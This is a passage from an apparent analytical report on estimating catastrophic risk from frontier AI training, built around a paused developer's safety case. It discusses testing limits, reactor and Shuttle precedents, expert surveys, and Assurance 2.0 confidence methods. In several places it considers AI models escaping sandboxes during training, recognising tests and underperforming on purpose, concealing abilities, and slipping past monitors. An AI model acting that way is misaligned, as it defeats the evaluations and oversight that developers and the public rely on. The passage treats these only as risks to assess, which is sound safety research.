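| Extra attempts because of AI | 10% | Assumed |
| Success rate of the extra attempts | 60% | The model completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 trials |
| Exposure if only vetted customers have access, compared with public access | 0.1% to 9%, depending on the attacker's skill | Assumed |

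The extra harm from this type of attack is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. Across all ten types, the total is $67.9 billion. Most of it comes from phishing and other low-skill attacks, whose success rates are also assumptions.

Only one value in the table comes from a test of the model, and even that is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model that succeeds in 2 of 10 trials, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, could have a true success rate from 3% to 56%. They also calculated the success rate for Mythos Preview's type of attack by multiplying experts' estimates for each step, and got 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the trials. The experts had considered a different kind of attack, which may explain part of the gap, but the researchers leave the question open.

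They make only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. The added harm runs from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion across the whole range for the baseline. They assume that AI does not help defenders, but if AI-assisted defence prevented three quarters of the harm from low-skill attacks, the central estimate would still be about $31 billion. Their figure for vetted customers is $0.32 billion, but it depends on the assumed exposure in the last row, so they present it as a target for auditors to check.

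The paused developer can't use much of this calculation. Anterola and colleagues put the harm from purely internal use at close to zero because they assume that almost no attackers would get access. They do not model an AI system that escapes during training. For AI that automates AI research, they consider it infeasible to model harm pathways and propose limiting the speed of progress instead.

The method failed earlier for biological weapons. The researchers divided an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, but decided they could not responsibly give a numerical estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these values, but nobody can check the estimates against real attacks.

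Tests cover only some of the steps needed to carry out an attack. AI models now do very well on questions about planning one, but few tests measure the physical work and hands-on skill that are the main obstacles. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores on laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance.

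A small product of step probabilities can also mislead if it leaves out alternative routes. If an attacker has two independent ways of obtaining an agent, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so a calculation that includes only one route understates that chance by almost half. For these reasons, Anterola and colleagues ended the biological part of their paper with a list of missing evidence.

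### How much clean tests can prove

A developer might hope to avoid these guesses by testing the system many times without a failure. Suppose that the system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, a tester who sees none can rule out any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. At the boundary,

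(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes 3 million. If the system fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

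Refuting a claimed low failure rate takes far fewer tests than supporting it. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 1% chance of failing in its first 100 trials. If a system claimed to have that rate fails that early, the claim is probably wrong.

An AI developer can easily run 30,000 tests, since it can run many copies of a model at once. But the developer's 1 in 10,000 is an annual limit, and a year of training may include many opportunities for disaster. Suppose the model attempts 10 million tasks in a year and could escape during any of them. To keep the annual chance of escape below 1 in 10,000, the chance per task must be below 1 in 100 billion. Showing this by testing alone would take 300 billion clean trials. A result of 30,000 clean trials would be compatible with a thousand escapes a year.

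Most escapes would not kill anyone, so the developer could divide the path to catastrophe into steps. If four things must go wrong in turn, and each has at most a 1 in 10 chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is at most 1 in 10,000. About 30 trials without a failure would support the limit for each step, so a risk model can reach a very small number with a modest amount of testing. But the testers must measure each step under the conditions that the earlier failures would create. A monitor that catches 9 in 10 ordinary mistakes may catch a much smaller share of the misbehavior of a model that has just broken out of its sandbox.

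Software engineers ran into the limits of testing long before frontier AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

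Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking how an observer's beliefs should change after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program runs for another t hours without failing, after t₀ clean hours, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. The observer can be 95% confident only that it will run for another 53 hours without failing. Someone with good reason to trust the program beforehand could be more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini show that for very low failure rates, almost all of the confidence would have to come from that earlier trust. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours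 without failing, someone would have to nearly believe that before the test began.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem either, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program and found that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight computer's standard. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

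Regulators have nevertheless approved software that they could not verify to this standard. *Design for Validation* reports that the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted as much about the Airbus A320, which the authority had certified. An international standard for safety-related electronics strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest level, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Engineers fill this gap with simple designs, careful processes and experience with similar products. Frontier models are not simple, and they are not very similar to any product with a long track record.

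### Models that recognise tests or change

The 3/n bound also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Unlike a valve, frontier models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, so the assumption may not hold for them. Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6's score may have fallen because the model recognised the trial and underperformed.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Of 30,000 trials without a failure, only 300 provide evidence about its behaviour in what it takes to be real use, so the upper bound on its failure probability there rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no bound. Testers usually don't know how many tests the model recognised, so they can't correct the bound.

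The number of independent trials can also be much smaller than the number of tests. If a developer makes 30,000 tests by rewording each of 600 situations 50 times, and the model responds the same way to every version of a situation, the developer has run only 600 independent trials. The bound is then 1 in 200. The tests must also represent real use, which is difficult when users include attackers who look for whatever the testers missed.

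If developers change the model, they also need new evidence that it is safe. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The repaired version therefore needs its own long record of running without failure before anyone can be confident in it. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure rate changes over time, testers have to measure it separately at each point, which takes even more testing.

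Reinforcement learning changes a model continually, so tests on a paused version are evidence about a model that the developer is about to alter. The results may not hold for the next version, even if each update is small. Engineers can build trust in a bridge or engine by improving a proven design a little at a time, because small changes there usually have small effects. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity, because a slight difference in input can produce a completely different output. Although the model trying to get out of the sandbox changes during the training run, tests of the sandbox itself stay useful for longer because the sandbox need not change.

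The developer might also point to its earlier training runs. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that it succeeds next time as

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after n successes in a row as (n+1)/(n+2). After ten training runs without a catastrophe, this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure on the next run. That isn't a realistic estimate of the eleventh run's risk, because the rule assumes no prior knowledge and people do know something about AI training. But it shows that ten good results provide very little of the support needed for a claim that the risk is 1 in 10,000. Supporting that claim from the record alone would take about 10,000 runs without a catastrophe, all of them similar to the next one.

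### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Other industries have had time to find out how accurate their risk estimates were. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team traced how equipment failures and operator errors could combine to melt a reactor's core, and estimated the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary claimed that a hundred reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people in one accident.

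In 1978, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of a core melt in that time would have been about 2.5%. One accident can't settle whether the rate was wrong, and the study had examined two plants whose designs differed from Three Mile Island's. The study was better at identifying the sources of risk. It had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed heavily, at a time when regulators concentrated on the sudden rupture of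 a large pipe. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Feynman noted that about 1 in 25 solid-fuel rockets had failed in the past. He thought better-made rockets might fail only 1 time in 100, but he doubted that the technology of the time could reduce the rate to 1 in 1,000.

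NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about 1 in a million. If the engineers' estimate had been right, it would have been about 39%.

Managers had also misread the evidence from earlier flights. Hot gas had eaten a third of the way through some of the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and NASA took this to mean that the seals had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never intended the seals to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody understood the erosion. An AI developer could make the same mistake if staff happened to stop a model's escape and the developer took this as proof that its safeguards had a comfortable margin.

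### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Nobody can yet score long-range forecasts of AI catastrophe against events. One available check is whether well-informed people agree, and they disagree enormously.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey does not give a probability, and a researcher could hold that view whether they thought the risk was 1% or 50%.

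Individual researchers have been more specific. Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in September that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no stated period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and developers don't agree to slow down. The three estimates differ in their time periods and conditions, so averaging them would be a mistake.

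Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Shendruk also quotes the Anthropic researcher's "within the next decade" and then restates it as "by 2030", which shows how easily the meaning of these percentages changes. The criticism of false precision is fair, and it applies equally to a developer that announces a probability of 1 in 10,000 based on its own judgment.

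Surveys with many participants avoid dependence on one person's opinion, but not the other problems. In a survey from May and June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both experts and superforecasters thought that AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. (Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions.)

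*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if AI development continued as usual, and only five if practical safeguards were in place. But the study's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. By the estimate Anterola and colleagues use, ordinary cybercrime already costs five times that dollar amount each year, so an expert could expect a financial catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

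Older surveys asked about extinction more directly. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. It also reports a mean of 50.5% among people who answered an adapted version of the question as they arrived at a Harvard talk on the subject. Those people had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced since the 2023 survey.

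Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Individual answers differed far more than these medians. According to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of answers ran from about 1 in a million to 37%, even after seven participants were excluded.

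Discussion has not easily resolved disagreement about these probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a difference of more than 160 times. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, these come to annual risks of about 1 in 350 and 1 in 64,000. The developer's 1 in 10,000 lies between them, although it covers only one company's training. The sceptics could therefore reasonably find the developer's figure surprisingly high, while the concerned group might find it implausibly low.

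The wording of a question can affect the answers as much as the choice of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey that asked researchers when AI would be able to do most human jobs and when it would fully automate labour. The median answers were more than 69 years apart. That survey concerned timing, but a developer's choice of words could similarly affect experts' answers about the risk of resuming.

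### Uses that survive a hundredfold error

Supporters of numerical estimates can accept all of this and still want the numbers. Collman and colleagues argue that others can criticise a number and the company can revise it. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of a tenfold increase in damage is much easier to prove wrong than a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase it. This is a good argument for making estimates, but whether an estimate is good enough to act on depends on the decision.

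Suppose that the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The true risk could then be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million a year, so the estimate can't show that the developer meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. To be sure of meeting that limit, the developer would need an estimate of at most 1 in a million. But an estimate above 1 in 100 would be enough to refuse permission, because the true risk would exceed the limit even if the estimate were a hundred times too high.

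By this test, the strongest claim in Anterola and colleagues holds up only partly. Their estimate for public access is 68 times their $1 billion benchmark, so it stays above the benchmark despite the uncertainty about the baseline, but it would fall below if it were a hundred times too high.

Separate risks are hard to rank when their estimates are very uncertain. If the estimates for a biological attack and a cyberattack could each be wrong by a factor of 100 in opposite directions, they would have to differ by a factor of more than 10,000 to show which risk was larger. Most rankings don't meet that standard, but they can still guide spending when a wrong choice is easy to reverse. Rankings are more reliable when the two estimates share their most doubtful inputs. For example, if the $500 billion baseline is too high, the figures for public and vetted access are too high by the same factor,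 so the ratio between them doesn't change.

When probabilities are very small, evidence best supports comparisons between safeguards. If every route to a catastrophe passes through one step, a safeguard that halves the chance of that step halves the total risk, whether the total is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The developer doesn't have to know the total, but it does have to know that the safeguard works and that the model or an attacker can't bypass it.

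A calculation can also show where to look for better evidence, even if its result is badly wrong. In the ransomware estimate, researchers can see which test to run next from the sevenfold gap between the two success rates. Murray and colleagues recommend using their models this way, to find the inputs that most affect the result or that experts disagree about most.

Some researchers would replace exact probabilities with broad bands for new and rare events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a scheme that sorts risks by likelihood and by severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Bands make people less likely to treat 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 11,000 as different results. They don't help a developer whose uncertainty covers several bands, some above the risk limit and some below it.

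## Doubt about the argument itself

The whole argument in a safety case may be wrong, perhaps because the model can leave by a route that nobody monitors. A margin of error doesn't account for this, because it covers only the inputs to the risk estimate, such as how often a monitor misses an escape attempt. In the earlier calculation, even a 5% chance that the argument is wrong can raise a stated risk of 1 in 10,000 about sixfold.

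### Two ways for a catastrophe to happen

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argued that if a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it is a mistake for a reader to simply adopt that figure. The figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and no argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself flawed.

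Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total probability has two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing a vertical bar for "given", the equation becomes

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

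The paused developer's safety case provides only P(X | A), the 1 in 10,000. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident that the argument is sound, and thinks that if it is unsound, the annual chance of catastrophe is 10%. The overall risk is then

0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001099,

or about 1 in 900. If a catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about ten to one that the argument had been wrong. If an unsound argument meant certain catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 1 in 100.

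An unsound argument could also have overstated the risk, but this makes little difference when the stated risk is close to zero. Correcting the developer's figure if it is too high can lower the estimate by at most 1 in 10,000, while correcting it if it is too low could raise the estimate by thousands of times as much. Ord and colleagues note that the adjustment hardly matters for a moderate risk. With the same 1% doubt and 10% fallback, a stated risk of 30% would become 29.8%.

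### How small the doubt has to be

If the risk under a sound argument is exactly 1 in 10,000, any chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is higher pushes the total over the limit. The developer therefore has to show a lower risk to leave room for that chance. The table gives the largest chance of error that keeps the overall risk within 1 in 10,000.

| Annual chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Overall risk with 1% doubt and a stated risk of 1 in 10,000 | Largest doubt allowed if the stated risk is 1 in 20,000 | Largest doubt allowed if the stated risk is zero |
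|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Certain | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the middle row, even a developer that claimed to have ruled out catastrophe entirely would need 99.9% confidence in its argument. Once doubt about the argument is much larger than the stated risk, lowering the stated risk further barely reduces the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing the risk of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one in a trillion chance that the physics behind that figure was mistaken would be 10²⁸ times larger than the figure itself.

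The chance of catastrophe given an unsound argument is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what went wrong. An arithmetic slip might barely change the risk, but several safeguards could fail together if the developer has misjudged whether the model is concealing its abilities. Ord and colleagues tested the collider's safety report by supposing that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flawed report then had to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no substantive argument for a figure that low. The collider has since run for years without disaster, but this would almost certainly have happened even if the risk had been 1 in a million.

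A developer can reduce this number with a second argument that works even if the first fails. The collider's physicists did this for black holes. They argued that any black hole would evaporate, and that one that didn't would be unlikely to lose its electric charge, which it would have to do to be dangerous. They also argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

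The paused developer might combine an argument about its sandbox with one about the model's limited abilities. Suppose the first has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the second fails in one of every ten cases where the first does. The chance that both fail is then 1 in 1,000. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 when at least one argument holds and 10% otherwise, the total is about 1 in 5,000. That is much lower than the 1 in 900 with the first argument alone, but still twice the limit. If both arguments depend on the same tests and those tests were too easy, the second adds very little.

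### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues identify three ways a risk argument can fail. The theory may be inadequate, the model that applies the theory to the case may leave something out, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. For the paused developer, the theory might be an account of how training shapes an AI's goals, and the model might be a diagram of the routes out of the sandbox.

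Experts have made all three kinds of error when the stakes were high. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

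No one has measured how often risk assessments are wrong, so Ord and colleagues looked for rough comparisons. One analysis estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound on serious flaws. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. Neither figure applies directly to an AI safety case, but 99% confidence in a new kind of argument, written by a company that wants to resume work, looks generous by comparison.

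The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had been running for five years when other researchers found a flaw that the physicists had missed. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. The flaw turned out to be harmless, because the corrected estimate was even lower.

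### How doubts accumulate

A frontier safety case may have dozens of sub-claims. If a top claim depends on twenty independent sub-claims, and a reviewer is 99% confident in each, the chance that all of them are true is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

That leaves 18% doubt. If the chance of catastrophe is still 10% when the argument is unsound, the paused developer's overall risk becomes about 1 in 55. To be 99% confident in the whole argument, the reviewer would need about 99.95% confidence in each sub-claim. Reducing the total doubt to the 1 in 2,000 in the table would require each sub-claim to have at most about a 1 in 40,000 chance of being false.

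Sub-claims are rarely independent. However they are related, the total doubt can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts, so confidence that all twenty are true is at least 80%. It is at most 99%, and reaches that only if all the sub-claims would fail together.

If the reviewer's confidence in each step is multiplied, splitting an argument into more steps can lower its score even when the steps make it clearer. Suppose a developer replaced twenty precise sub-claims with five vague ones, and the reviewer was 99% confident in each sub-claim in both versions. The result would rise from 82% to 95% without making anything safer.

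Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, stopped recommending multiplication for general use, partly for this reason. They now choose the calculation according to how the sub-claims support the claim above them. If two different methods both support one claim, they multiply the doubts instead of the confidences. For example, 95% confidence from testing and 90% from an automated analysis of the code leave 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% doubt, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But this assumes the methods fail independently. If the reviewer is only 90% confident of that, the result falls back to about 90%. Where sub-claims cover separate situations, they take an average weighted by each situation's share of the concern.

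Averaging confidence across sub-claims can hide a weak one among many strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should reject a weak sub-claim before they calculate anything. Even so, an average doesn't suit a claim that every route out of a sandbox is closed, since one open route is enough for an escape. A developer making that claim should multiply the confidence in each sub-claim, or add up the doubts.

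### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

The calculation is the last stage of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020). The method aims for a conclusion so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they assess a case by its logic, its probabilities, how well it withstands challenge, and the risks that remain.

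The writers first make each step deductive, so that true sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. Any condition a step depends on becomes a separate "side-claim". For example, the step "The monitor catches escape attempts, so the model can't escape unnoticed" needs the side-claim that the monitor covers every escape route. A reviewer can then ask for evidence that it does.

The reviewers next ask how much each piece of evidence should change their minds. A test that a bad system would probably pass is weak evidence. In an invented example, Bloomfield and Rushby gave correct software a 98.5% chance of passing its tests and incorrect software a 33% chance, so a pass multiplied the odds that the software was correct by only about three. Incorrect software passed so often mainly because the standard used to mark the tests was faulty. Once they required a check that the specification was easy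 to test against, incorrect software passed only 13% of the time, and a pass multiplied the odds by more than seven. An AI developer that uses one model to grade another's behaviour has the same reason to check the grader.

Critics then search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Suppose the paused developer claims that its sandbox is secure because hired attackers failed to get out. A log showing that the model had contacted an outside server would rebut the claim. Learning that the attackers had only two days would undermine the evidence. If they had attacked an older version of the sandbox, their results might be accurate but fail to support a claim about the new one.

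Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved doubt, or "defeater", counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The developer can refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt as a residual risk. The developer may accept only doubts whose risk is below a set threshold, and must also monitor how many it accepts, since ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool might be tolerable when a hundred would not be.

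### A trial on a frontier AI case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a published template for arguing that an AI system can't significantly help with cyberattacks. They concentrated on the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three sub-claims supported it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within the next five, and the company shuts the system down within one more.

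The researchers assigned illustrative probabilities to these sub-claims and to four side-claims, such as that the shutdown drills were realistic. The seven values ranged from 60% to 90%. Multiplying them gave about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence was zero. To reach 95% confidence, all seven claims would have needed a probability of about 99.3%, and this argument was only a small part of a full case. Bloomfield and Rushby later confirmed that multiplication is the right calculation here, because each step depends on the previous one succeeding.

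Barrett and colleagues also looked for a reproducible way to obtain such probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers. Because they lacked human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered until their estimates were close together, for at most five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the probabilities from Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

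The researchers then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the template were to hold. It gave seven a probability between 62% and 73%, including that developers have reasons not to shut a system down and that serious attacks may stay secret. It gave only 19% to the eighth, that models scheme to defeat the training used to reveal their abilities. Repeated runs produced similar answers, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, because 50 copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Success on public forecasting questions also doesn't show that the panel can judge doubts about a safety case, because there are no known answers to check those judgments against.

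The ranking of defeaters was more useful than the totals. Barrett and colleagues scored each defeater by how likely it was to hold, how much confidence would rise if the developer refuted it, and how much work investigating it would take. Evidence that past attacks had gone unnoticed for weeks scored 1.38, and evidence that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure scored 0.85, so a team would investigate the unnoticed attacks first. The scores depend on the weights the team chooses, and the method assumes that defeaters are unrelated.

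The procedure was hardest to apply to the least familiar aspects of frontier AI. The template relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, but it is hard to estimate how well a monitor will detect attacks that no one has seen. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment before anyone accepts such a doubt, but it doesn't give a method for doing one or specify how much confidence is enough.

Barrett and colleagues are more positive about searching for doubts. They compare the writers of a safety case to defence lawyers, who can argue one side because someone else argues the other. In their procedure, the team attacks its own case first, followed by colleagues who didn't work on it and then outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which an external review found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved in the review attributed the finding to the outsiders' lack of a strong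 bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

### Conservative Bayesian bounds

In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a reviewer starts with a full prior, which describes how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and updates it as evidence arrives. Few people can justify a full prior, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs a reviewer can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic result.

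*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives an example of such a belief: "90% confident" that the chance of a catastrophic failure from some unsafe state is below 1 in 1,000. Before any testing, the worst prior puts the good 90% right at 1 in 1,000 and the other 10% at certain failure, so the expected chance of failure is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1.

This is the total-probability formula with the most pessimistic fallback. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who is 99% confident in the argument and assumes the worst about the remaining 1% arrives at the paused developer's 1 in 100.

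Testing lowers the bound on the probability of failure quickly at first. A run of 100 independent trials without a failure rules out a system that always fails, and the worst prior that still fits gives a probability of about 1 in 720. After 1,000 such trials, the bound is about 1 in 960. It never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many trials succeed, because the reviewer has given no reason to think the true rate is lower than that. A developer could use such a bound for an alarm or a sandbox wall, which it can test repeatedly, but not for the catastrophe itself, because it can't run trials of one.

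Reviewers can also relax the assumption that trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives bounds for a sceptic who thinks the results may be correlated. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that the worst prior for estimating an average failure rate differs from the worst prior for judging confidence that the rate is below a limit. A reviewer who uses the wrong one will get an answer that is too optimistic while believing it is cautious.

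### Are confidence figures any better than risk figures?

A sceptic can object that this replaces one guess with two. If nobody can justify the estimate of 1 in 10,000, nobody can justify 99% confidence in the argument for it either, or the 10% chance of catastrophe if that argument fails.

Many people who work with safety cases share this distrust. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one a positive view. The safety researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods and found that some gave absurd results. In one, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their own method avoids this because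 reviewers would reject such a case before calculating anything. But they regard the figures as subjective judgments, most useful for comparing arguments and finding weak points. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* recommends overall probabilities mainly for less critical systems, and a frontier training run does not belong in that category.

Reviewers can instead record each unresolved defeater, a specific reason the argument might fail. A decision-maker who reads "We don't know whether the model recognised the escape tests" learns what is wrong and what to do about it, but learns neither from "93% confident". Another reviewer can check the entry, and the developer can't remove it by adjusting an assumption.

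A list of doubts is harder to summarise fairly. Diemert and colleagues describe one proposal, which is to report how many of the identified defeaters have been resolved, so 18|20 means two of twenty remain open. This count gives a fatal doubt the same weight as a trivial one. It also rewards teams for searching less thoroughly, since a team that found five doubts and resolved them all would look better than one that found fifty and resolved forty-five.

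A list of defeaters also requires judgments of probability. Someone who accepts an open defeater as minor has judged it unlikely to matter, even if they never write down a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who can't avoid a choice must rely on rough, contested probabilities from experts. It compares their position to that of the engineers who had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against launching the Space Shuttle Challenger. A paused developer can't avoid a choice either, because staying paused is a decision.

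The objection is a bigger problem for a developer that claims 99.9% confidence than for a reviewer who doubts it, because the developer's figure must be accurate to within a fraction of a percent. The reviewer only has to make a rough case that the doubt is larger than the table allows, and can do so by citing one serious, unresolved defeater. The formula is therefore best used to work out how much doubt the claim can tolerate. The next step is to ask whether anyone who has read the list of open defeaters would endorse a figure that low.

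Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning could be flawed, and they apply the formula to that possibility too. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 needs no correction, and a 10% chance that the corrected figure of 1 in 900 is right. That reader should still put the risk at about 1 in 5,000, twice the developer's limit.

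## Qualitative standards of sufficient safety

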